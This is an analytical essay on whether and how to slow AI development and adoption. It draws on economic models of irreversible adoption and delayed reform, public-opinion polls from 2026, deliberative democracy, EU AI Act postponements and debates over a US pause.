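*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

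Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In their main example, the probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is on its way takes 20 years to arrive on average. After ten quiet years the probability has fallen to about 13%, and after twenty to about 8%. A sector should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck

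Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. With the starting values of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, the gain must exceed 0.5% of the loss. Even that small percentage can be a large amount, because the loss covers every future year.

As μ falls, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best path is therefore gradual adoption, which usually speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, so its only reason for caution is to avoid irreversible commitments.

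Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, but almost 60 if it adds 1.8. This is because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with the value of everything the technology will produce later.

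The formula shows how strong the first effect is. If yearly damage in a sector would be three times output, the middle of the paper's range, and the old and new technologies are equally productive, the loss from being stuck would equal about 190 years of output in the slower case and about 1,050 in the faster one. The second figure is so large because the damage grows by 3.8% a year while the model discounts the future at 4%, so harm a century away counts almost as much as harm today.

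The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a timetable. They assume that a stuck sector stays stuck for ever and that the damage keeps growing because nobody finds a remedy. The result also reverses if the harm is smaller than the benefit, in which case faster progress justifies faster adoption. If officials cannot tell whether the harm will be larger or smaller than the benefit, any chance that it will be larger lengthens the best delay.

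Firms adopt AI too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation that could be disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-harm sectors adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. Like Lehr and Restrepo's tax, this slows adoption without restricting research.

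### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is deciding whether to put AI tutors in every school for two periods. The tutors bring a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that they also do harm of 30 in each period, perhaps because pupils never learn to work alone. The average result is 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 per period, so a minister who looked only at the average would go ahead.

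Now suppose that schools cannot go back once they have adopted the tutors, and that research will settle the question by the end of the first period whether or not schools use them. Adopting now gives 1 + 1 = 2. Waiting gives nothing in the first period. In the second, the government adopts the tutors only if they are safe, which gives 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better because the government gives up 1 in the first period to avoid a 30% chance of losing 20 in the second.

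The answer changes if schools can go back, or if people can learn about the harm only by using the tutors:

| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the harm, schools cannot go back | 2 | **7** |
| Research reveals the harm, schools can go back | **8** | 7 |
| Only use reveals the harm, schools cannot go back | **2** | 1 |
| Only use reveals the harm, schools can go back | **8** | 1 |

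Waiting wins only in the first row, which is the case Acemoglu and Lensman study.

The first row can also show why faster progress may favour waiting. Suppose the chance of harm is only 10%, so that the average result is 7 per period. Adopting now gives 14 and waiting gives 9, so the government should adopt now. But if AI becomes five times as powerful by the second period, and its benefits and harms both grow fivefold, adopting now gives 7 + 35 = 42 and waiting gives 45. Waiting still gives up 7 in the first period, but the expected loss it avoids in the second has risen from 2 to 10.

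### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harms at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. They call this a simplification but not an unreasonable one, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that regulators often learn about harms by seeing the technology in use. If so, delaying adoption also delays the evidence the government is waiting for, as in the last two rows of the table.

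If a government can reverse its decision, learning from use may even justify adopting something that looks harmful on average. If the chance that the tutors do harm rises to 45%, the first period brings an average loss of 3.5, but the government learns whether they do harm, and the second period brings an average gain of 5.5. Adopting is worth 2 overall, whereas a government that learned nothing would never adopt.

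Gans thinks laboratory tests are weakest where the harm depends on how people respond. Generative AI might at first demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn, so a short test could lead regulators to hold back something useful. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. The effect on jobs is also hard to judge before real deployment, according to Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*.

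Governments can often answer this objection with a limited trial. If a tenth of schools adopt the tutors irreversibly, and the trial is certain to reveal any harm, the expected result is 6.5, close to the 7 from waiting for research and much better than the 2 from adopting everywhere. But a trial may miss the harm. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting it equals the share of adoption, so a trial in a tenth of schools would detect it only one time in ten. The expected result would then be 1.6, worse than adopting everywhere. The best plan would be to start with about 58% of schools, for an expected result of 3.

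Gans's assumption is too pessimistic for many harms. In a country with ten million pupils, a trial in 1% of schools would include about 100,000 pupils, enough to detect a common harm quickly. It might miss a rare harm or one that takes ten years to appear. Gans wrote in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) that he prefers small experiments to a pause. People still disagree about what everyone else should do while the trial runs.

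Small trials can underestimate job loss. If one city lets AI replace its clerks, they may find work in the next city, but not if every city has done the same. AT&T's city-by-city switch to dialling was an accidental staged release, but Feigenbaum and Gross published their study of it in 2024, far too late to help the operators. A staged release can inform policy only if someone collects data from the start, and Amodei wants governments to expand their economic statistics for this purpose.

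Gans's objection is weaker against slowing research. If frontier models improved more slowly while people kept using existing ones, regulators would keep learning from that use. Their findings would also stay relevant for longer, because a year-long study of a model is less useful if newer models have replaced it before the study is published. Regulators would still learn little about harms that require abilities no released model has.

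The case for waiting is strongest when a decision cannot be reversed and testers can find the danger beforehand. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, but testers can measure how well the model writes cyberattacks before anyone downloads it. A council that wants an AI assistant to answer questions about parking permits has little reason to wait, because it can switch the assistant off.

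Displacement falls between these cases because it appears mainly once AI is in use, and many workers never recover from it. Reducing the harm may therefore be more useful than waiting to learn about it. In the example, suppose schools could protect pupils well enough to cut the possible harm from 30 to 12. Adopting now would give 12.8 even if schools could never go back, compared with 7 for waiting. Good retraining and wage insurance could similarly reduce the harm to workers, and a government that had them in place would need to know less before letting adoption go ahead.

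## Why the public might be owed time to decide

The argument from fair process is that people should have a say in decisions that reshape their lives, including how fast AI should change them. On this view, denying them that say is wrong in itself, even if a government retrains its displaced workers and staffs its regulators well. A say is worth little unless people have had time to understand the alternatives and can still choose among them. If AI transforms work and politics before people have had that time, no one can give them a say afterwards, however good the results.

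Suppose that while his wife is abroad, a man sells the house they own together. He gets an excellent price and pays her half. Even though the money is fair, she can object that he had no right to decide alone. The public could make a similar complaint about a company that automated most office work, even if it shared the profits equally.

Some philosophers disagree. Richard Arneson argues that a political procedure is only as good as the results it tends to produce, so a fair result would leave nobody with a grievance. But people disagree about which results are fair. One citizen might want the gains from AI in cash, while another would rather keep human teachers in schools, even if that meant less money. A company that decides alone imposes its own answer, and Arneson would still need a reason to expect it to choose well. Most Americans seem to lack one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The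 Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who can vote. If a town votes against building an airport, for example, the people under the planned flight path may be unaffected only because they could vote. Goodin concludes that a say must go to everyone whom any of the options might affect, which would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. Since no such electorate exists, he considers substitutes, such as compensating outsiders for the harm a country's decisions do to them.

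This conclusion is less strange for AI than for most subjects, because decisions about frontier models could affect nearly everyone. It also sets a standard that no single country can meet, since a call-centre worker in Manila may have as much at stake in American AI policy as a clerk in Ohio but cannot vote in American elections.

Robert Nozick made a well-known objection to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it, because the decision is hers. AI companies could likewise claim that decisions about their models are theirs, since the law lets a firm sell a better product even if its rivals' employees lose their jobs. The comparison works best for effects that people can avoid.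 A translator who refuses to use a chatbot still has to compete with one, and nobody can opt out of a change in who holds political power.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Jürgen Habermas argues that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, and that laws get their legitimacy from open debate and a fair legislative process. Such debate takes time, because citizens have to learn what is at stake, hear what others would lose, and put objections to the people in charge and get answers. A referendum on AI next week would give everyone a vote but would skip most of this.

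Habermas was writing about laws, and no legislature has passed a law requiring AI companies to move quickly. Someone who applies his theory here has to argue that leaving the pace of AI development to the market is also a political choice, because legislatures write the property, copyright and liability rules that the companies rely on. That is true, but it is equally true of every other industry, so they also need a reason to single out AI. The best candidates are the size of the change and the difficulty of reversing it.

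The process argument also doesn't guarantee a slowdown. If citizens deliberated properly and chose to go faster, the argument's supporters would have to accept the result.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

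Because the signatories want both conditions met, solving alignment would not be enough to lift the ban. The public would still have to agree. At present it does not, at least in the United States, where over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

The statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify which public must give it. If the threshold were 60%, 41% of voters could block something the other 59% wanted. Such a veto goes beyond the equal say that the all-affected principle supports. Many constitutions set a similarly high bar for amendments, and an irreversible decision may deserve one too.

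### What Americans say about the speed of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) adds a sixth.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Too fast, or should slow or stop | About right, or keep current pace | Too slow, or should speed up |
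|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | "the use of artificial intelligence" | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | US adults | whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | what companies should do about the speed of "research and development" | 55% (12% stop) | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | whether companies should stop or slow "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% (30% stop) | 14% | 5% |
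| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast" | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 21% | 1% |

Every poll found a majority on the same side, so one badly worded question is unlikely to explain the result. But wording still seems to matter a good deal. Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies should do about a week apart, and support for slowing or stopping was 22 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll, which tied the delay to safety checks. Its 77% is evidence of support for a safety slowdown, but much weaker evidence of support for a slowdown to give workers time. Only Fox News asked about the use of AI, which is what puts people out of work.

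Concern about workers does show up in other answers. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said protecting the country's workforce should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on the pace of AI since the spring. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82% and 59%, though that sample included only registered voters. In between, Trump had publicly rejected calls for a slowdown, and some voters may have followed their party. Party loyalty cannot fully explain the changes, because the share of independents who said "too quickly" also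 rose, from 59% to 74%, over a summer when AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

### When the question names a cost

It costs nothing to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Several pollsters have therefore asked people to choose between caution and something they might want, and caution has won by more than it does in the plain questions:

- 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% preferred speed, in a Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.
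- 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow AI down, and 9% opposed them, in the Quinnipiac poll.
- 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). The other 23% preferred speed even at the price of mistakes.
- About eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll from December 2025 preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

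These margins probably overstate how much people would give up. Each question pairs the delay with an attractive benefit, such as safety rules or getting things right, but is vague about what people would lose, referring to "breakthroughs" rather than "a treatment for your mother's cancer". The pollsters also didn't ask whether people would accept higher prices, or a later cure, so that others had time to change jobs, which is the trade the adaptation argument requires.

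An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, suggests how much a more pointed question can change people's answers. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Even then, half preferred limits. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that most Americans think it at least somewhat important that the United States leads in AI, so many must want both leadership and a slower pace.

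Voters also don't treat AI as urgent. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. In the same poll, voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. But the poll was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, and few people would side with the billionaires when the question is worded that way. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, slightly more than chose the states (26%) or Congress (24%).

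### What deliberation adds

Most people answer a poll without having studied the subject. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts and argue in small groups, and then survey them again. At a 2019 deliberative poll called America in One Room, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy. Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Views on the speed of AI could change as much, in either direction.

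Organisers have tried similar methods on questions about AI, but not on how fast it should be developed. In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a machine. This was useful advice for a company designing a product, but Meta chose the questions and did not ask whether the product should be built.

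In 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, its government convened a panel of sixty randomly selected residents. They met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April and wrote a shared vision for AI in Europe. The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, because negotiators had settled its substance in December 2023.

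Ireland gave its public time to decide whether to change its constitution on abortion. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair spent five weekends on the issue between November 2016 and April 2017 and recommended a change. Parliament then held its own inquiry, and voters approved the change in May 2018, 18 months after the assembly first met. At the current rate of progress, the length of tasks AI can do, as measured by METR's time horizon, would double five times in that period, for example from one hour to 32 hours.

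A slowdown would reduce that problem, but a government can start consulting the public without one. Sixty people can meet for three weekends however fast AI advances, and their conclusions would carry more weight if legislators promised beforehand to debate and vote on them.

### Is a slower pace any more legitimate?

A slowdown also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone waiting for a new drug has as much at stake as a translator afraid of losing work, and the all-affected principle gives both a say. Supporters of a slowdown often answer that a country can speed up later but cannot undo a transformation. This is a good answer for the country as a whole, but not for a patient who dies during the delay. The argument justifies a delay only for as long as the public needs to reach a decision, and only for uses of AI that would be hard to reverse.

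If the public is owed a say in how fast AI develops, it is also owed a say in any decision to slow down. If the heads of a few AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, the public has had no more say than when they agreed to race. Amodei's remark that society should have time to deliberate is welcome, but he should not decide how much time it gets.

AI policy played no part in the 2024 presidential election, according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, so the result is weak evidence of what voters wanted from it. That weakens another objection, that Americans have already had their say by electing a government that favours speed. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. Democracies let elected leaders do unpopular things, and a poll does not cancel an election. But Democrats and Republicans alike now think the government has done too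 little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, and it is not obvious whom they should vote for instead. In Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 39% of adults say neither party can be trusted to handle AI well.

This objection answers anyone who calls the government's policy illegitimate merely because most people dislike it, but it does not show that the public has deliberated. If Congress held hearings on the speed of AI, voters then made it an issue in an election, and the new Congress still chose to move fast, the complaint that the public had not deliberated would be much weaker in the United States, though people in other countries could still make it.

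Another objection is that nobody voted on the printing press, the car or the smartphone, and that many useful inventions would have arrived late or not at all if inventors had needed the public's consent. But most earlier technologies spread slowly enough that people had many chances to influence how they lived with them. Cities introduced traffic lights and driving tests over decades while cars were still spreading, and the automation of American telephone exchanges was only about half finished after twenty years.

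A fast enough change removes those chances, and that is the best reason to treat AI differently. The argument is strong for systems that could replace most office workers within a few years, or give one company or government lasting power over everyone else, but it doesn't cover the many uses of AI that people can easily reverse.

### Slowing down to avoid a crackdown

People who want AI to advance as fast as possible, often called accelerationists, may have a reason to accept a slower pace. Rao (2026) gives *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects the speed of AI progress to alarm politicians sooner or later. If they have no careful way to slow it, they will use crude ones, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning the release of new models. The worst outcome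 for the industry would be something close to nationalisation, with security officials deciding who may build and use AI. Pacing might keep progress slow enough to avoid this.

With invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of a crackdown that stops AI progress for five years. The expected delay is 1.5 years. If pacing costs six months but halves the chance to 15%, the expected delay falls to 1.25 years, so even an accelerationist should prefer it. In general, pacing pays off if

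fall in the chance of a crackdown × length of the crackdown > delay from pacing

Here pacing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than ten percentage points. If the crackdown would last only one year, pacing could never be worthwhile, because it would have to lower the chance by fifty points, and the chance starts at only thirty percent.

There are signs of a backlash against AI. According to Semafor, the share of American adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% after two years of improving attitudes, and nearly eight in ten expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. The main pro-AI campaign group raised no new money in the quarter before the midterm elections (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Candidates from both parties have backed pauses on data centres. Mike Rogers, the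 Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, wants a one-year moratorium. In a Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*).

Pacing would not change the cause of much of this anger. Politicians who criticise data centres talk about electricity bills, and a data centre uses power whether it is training a new model or running an old one. One form of pacing that Leicht discusses would move computing power from research to serving customers. This would slow the development of frontier models but give employers more AI to use, which could speed up job losses and make the backlash worse. Pacing is more likely to prevent the kind of crackdown Leicht mostly has in mind, one that follows a frightening accident or a sudden jump in capability.

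Leicht's argument also gives the public a much smaller role than Habermas would. It treats voters' anger as a danger for the industry to avoid, so a slowdown that kept people calm would succeed even if nobody asked them what they wanted. The process argument would also require somebody to use the time to ask. When Axios questioned nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about halting AI development, none backed the idea and almost none criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to backing it when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

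## The objection that extra time is rarely used well

One answer to Emanuel's question is that governments would do nothing with the time. Legislatures tend to pass difficult measures when voters are angry or a deadline is days away, and a slowdown makes both less likely. A labour minister given two years to prepare for job losses will probably spend them on whatever is urgent that week. Society would then give up two years of new medicines and cheaper services and be no better prepared for the disruption.

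Economists have long studied a similar delay by governments that let debt and inflation grow for years after everyone knew they would have to act. In two of their models, making a delay more comfortable also makes it longer.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Higher taxes can end a debt crisis, and waiting only makes ending it more expensive. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) ask why countries wait anyway. In their model, everyone agrees that taxes must rise, but whichever group gives in first pays the larger share, so each tries to outlast the others. This is a war of attrition, a term biologists use for two animals fighting over a prize until one drops out.

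France, Germany and Italy had this kind of stand-off after the First World War, with the right favouring taxes on purchases and the left favouring levies on wealth. They often settled on terms that somebody had already rejected. In France, for example, Raymond Poincaré's successful programme of 1926 closely resembled his failed programme of 1924.

Each group in the model knows how much the delay hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the others. A group gives in when

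chance that the other side gives in now × what that would save = cost of waiting a little longer

At first the other side seems likely to surrender, because it may be hurting badly. Each month it holds out makes it less likely that it is hurting that much, until even a patient group gives up.

Suppose employers and unions agree that their country needs a $30 billion retraining fund. The side that gives in first will pay $20 billion and the other $10 billion, so outlasting the other side saves $10 billion. If delay costs each side $1 billion a year, each will wait as long as it sees more than a 10% chance that the other will give in within the year. If slowing AI halves the cost of delay, each will wait until that chance falls to 5%, and the fund will arrive later.

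Alesina and Drazen draw the same conclusion about indexation, which raises wages or pensions automatically as prices rise. This makes inflation easier to live with, so countries with indexation should take longer to end inflation. If the groups had to share the cost of reform equally, nobody would gain by waiting and reform would happen at once.

In the model in Drazen and Grilli's *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1990), very high inflation can leave a country better off because it pushes the opposing groups to settle. Indexation delays the settlement and does not change expected welfare.

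A simple version of the retraining example has the same property. Suppose each side has a 10% chance per year of giving in. The fund then arrives after five years on average, by which time the two sides have lost $10 billion between them. With the slowdown, each side's chance is 5% and the average wait is ten years, but the losses are half as large each year, so the total is again $10 billion. The fund arrives five years later on average, the total losses are no smaller, and the country also bears any harm from slower AI.

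### Do crises bring reform?

The evidence is mixed. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) studied a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, when they were new, or when they had large majorities.

*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) studied structural reforms instead, which change how whole markets work, and found no support for the idea that crises bring them about. It also found that after a financial crisis, democracies neither opened nor closed their economies, while autocracies liberalised less. A new system for retraining workers is closer to a structural reform than to a tax rise, so this study is probably the better guide to AI.

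Crises can also bring harmful changes. *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, by Fidrmuc and Mayes, discusses the link between crises and political change, with examples including Nazism in Germany as well as China's economic liberalisation after 1978.

### Where the comparison with budgets fails

Alesina and Drazen think that any policy change with large winners and losers can start a war of attrition, so their model could apply to AI. But they assume that everyone already agrees that reform is needed, whereas nobody yet knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, and politicians disagree about whether to do anything. In the model, a group that waits learns only how stubborn its opponents are. Waiting to act on AI could also produce employment statistics and trial results, which might change what people want.

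Building the capacity to retrain workers also takes time. Germany's government ended hyperinflation in November 1923, three months after taking office, using emergency powers to rule by decree. A government can't produce ten thousand experienced instructors that way. A crisis might persuade it to start training them, but many of the people who needed help would have lost their jobs before the first course opened.

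Relying on pressure is also unfair to those who feel it most. In the model, the group that suffers most from delay gives in first and pays the larger share, and Alesina and Drazen point out that this group may be the poor. The working class bore a disproportionate share of the cost of the French settlement of 1926. An unemployed clerk cannot hold out for as long as a software company, so a deal struck at the height of the job losses would probably favor the company. That is a reason for anyone who wants to slow AI out of fairness to workers to be wary of waiting for a crisis to force a settlement.

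Finally, a slowdown makes delay more comfortable for workers but costs AI companies money. In the model, a group gives in immediately if everybody knows it has the most to lose from waiting. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) makes a political version of this argument, describing a moratorium on data centres as the only leverage people have to force democratic control of AI.

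The data-centre bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 follows this logic. Its moratorium would last until new laws prevented job displacement, limited the damage from data centres and shared AI companies' wealth with the public (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The companies would then have a reason to want those laws, but they would have just as much reason to lobby for repeal of the moratorium, which might be easier to get. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) opposes the bill from the left, arguing that blocking data centres won't create democratic oversight of AI.

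### When nobody prepares

Slower change can help even if a government does nothing until people lose their jobs. Suppose AI will eliminate 10% of jobs, either at 2% a year for five years or at 1% a year for ten. The table shows the share of jobs lost before help arrives if the government needs three years to organise it.

| What makes the government start | Fast change | Slow change |
|---|---|---|
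| The first job losses | 6% | 3% |
| A total of 4% of jobs lost | 10% | 7% |
| More than 1.5% of jobs lost in a single year | 8% | 10% (help never comes) |

Slower change does harm only in the last row, where the losses are never sudden enough to alarm anyone. The objection is therefore strongest if governments react to shocks but ignore steady decline. America's response to Chinese imports suggests they sometimes do, since the losses built up over many years and government payments replaced only about a tenth of the lost income.

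Job losses from AI may be harder to ignore. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that losses in a few places could become a national issue, especially if they hit young graduates, because many voters have children who hope for office careers.

A complete pause would only postpone these losses unless the government began preparing during it.

### What governments did after the 2023 letter

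The 2023 letter asked for six months. By late 2026, governments had had more than seven times that long, although AI had kept advancing throughout.

| | First steps | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | Britain opened one in November 2023, and the US announced its own that week | Britain's grew to about 250 staff; the US took the word "safety" out of its institute's name in 2025 |
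| EU law | The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 | The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems |
| US federal policy | President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report safety tests of their most powerful models | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, then issued one of his own after a new model's hacking ability alarmed officials |
| US state law | Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024; California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025 | Colorado delayed its law before it took effect |
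| Help for workers | Some states began work on limits to automation and a right to retraining | Too early to judge |

The EU's postponement of some AI Act rules is the best-documented case of a preparation period ending before the preparations were finished. The Act gave companies two years to prepare for its rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software. But the technical standards that companies needed to turn the law's general requirements into practical steps were not ready. The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (CADE Project, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026).

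The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It gave stand-alone systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had the standards and guidelines before the rules applied (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

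The deadline did make lawmakers act, but they acted by postponing it. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) explains that they gave the postponement priority because the August date was near. They passed the amendment in eight months, whereas the original Act took more than three years. Two years had not been enough time to prepare, and pressure in the last week could not have produced the missing standards.

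American policy is an example of a government acting under pressure without having prepared. The Trump administration was committed to leaving AI alone until Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be very good at hacking. Leicht told ChinaTalk that an overreaction was to be expected because the government had built so little expertise.

The resulting policy suits the threat of hacking, since defenders with early access to a model can fix their software before attackers get the model. Leicht thinks the policy would do little against a model that could design diseases, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against every disease it might design. Pressure made a reluctant government act, but preparation would probably have led to a better policy.

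Workers got the least, and most current proposals to help them are still ideas. Brookings, an American think tank, divides these proposals into "brakes" that limit automation to gain time, "steers" that influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. Governments do not even have good data on whether firms use AI to replace staff or to help them, because AI companies hold most of it.

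This fits the war-of-attrition model fairly well. A safety institute is cheap, and a government can open one without making any large group worse off, but somebody has to pay for retraining. A simpler explanation is that American unemployment stayed low, so politicians saw no emergency.

Governments did little for workers even though nobody had slowed AI, which counts against the idea that rapid progress makes institutions prepare. But supporters of a slowdown also have to explain why a few more years would produce programmes that the previous three and a half years did not.

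### Leicht's case against a pause

Responding to the Sanders bill in *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht (2026) argues that a pause would be bad policy even for people whose main concern is catastrophe. The votes for a pause would have to come from people worried about jobs, electricity bills, the environment, the power of technology companies or human extinction. They could agree to stop AI without agreeing on what should happen next.

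Leicht thinks a pause confined to the United States would be worse than none, because chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no influence. An international treaty could prevent that but would take years to negotiate. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic moratorium, celebrate it as a victory and leave the treaty for later. In this version of the objection, the extra time is wasted because passing the moratorium removes the pressure to negotiate the treaty.

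Leicht also considers the present situation lucky, because democracies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI, several private companies share the lead, and a shortage of computing power limits how suddenly AI can improve. A pause might undo these advantages. He would start with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, then develop a market in independent audits, and use the auditors' findings to design narrow laws.

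*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people want a pause to improve the situation, while Leicht treats it as a gamble on a new one. Its author expects national security officials to oppose an American pause that left other countries free to continue, leading the president to either veto it or seek an international agreement. The author also argues that, under Leicht's plan, governments will not have prepared a way to stop a system that an audit reveals is too dangerous to build. According to the reply, campaigners have "already wasted 3 years" on weaker demands.

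Leicht answered that his point about gambling was underdeveloped but still right. He doubts that the AI industry's finances would survive a pause. Work might then resume under worse conditions, perhaps with governments in charge or out of sight of the people who had wanted the pause. He also found the prediction about security officials too convenient, because the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years but too weak to block it.

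The author replied that a pause is such a large demand that it would pass only if most people understood the danger, in which case they would want it to be international. On this view, campaigners with too little influence to shape a pause would also have too little to do much harm.

Leicht has the stronger argument about coalitions, since politicians often pass only the easy part of a plan. But his point weakens the case for slowing AI to allow adaptation less than the case for slowing it for safety. He expects campaigners against AI catastrophe to lose the negotiations over details because almost every other group in the coalition has more supporters. Workers are one of those larger groups, so a pause passed by this coalition might well include something for them, though Leicht expects a symbolic attack on technology companies rather than a good retraining system.

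A pause meant to protect jobs might also never end. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht for ChinaTalk, thinks a government that paused AI for this reason would not dare to restart it. In that case, nobody would have a deadline for using the extra time.

### Speeding up adaptation instead

If institutions are too slow, the obvious alternative to slowing AI is to speed them up. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Lichtenberg, 2026).

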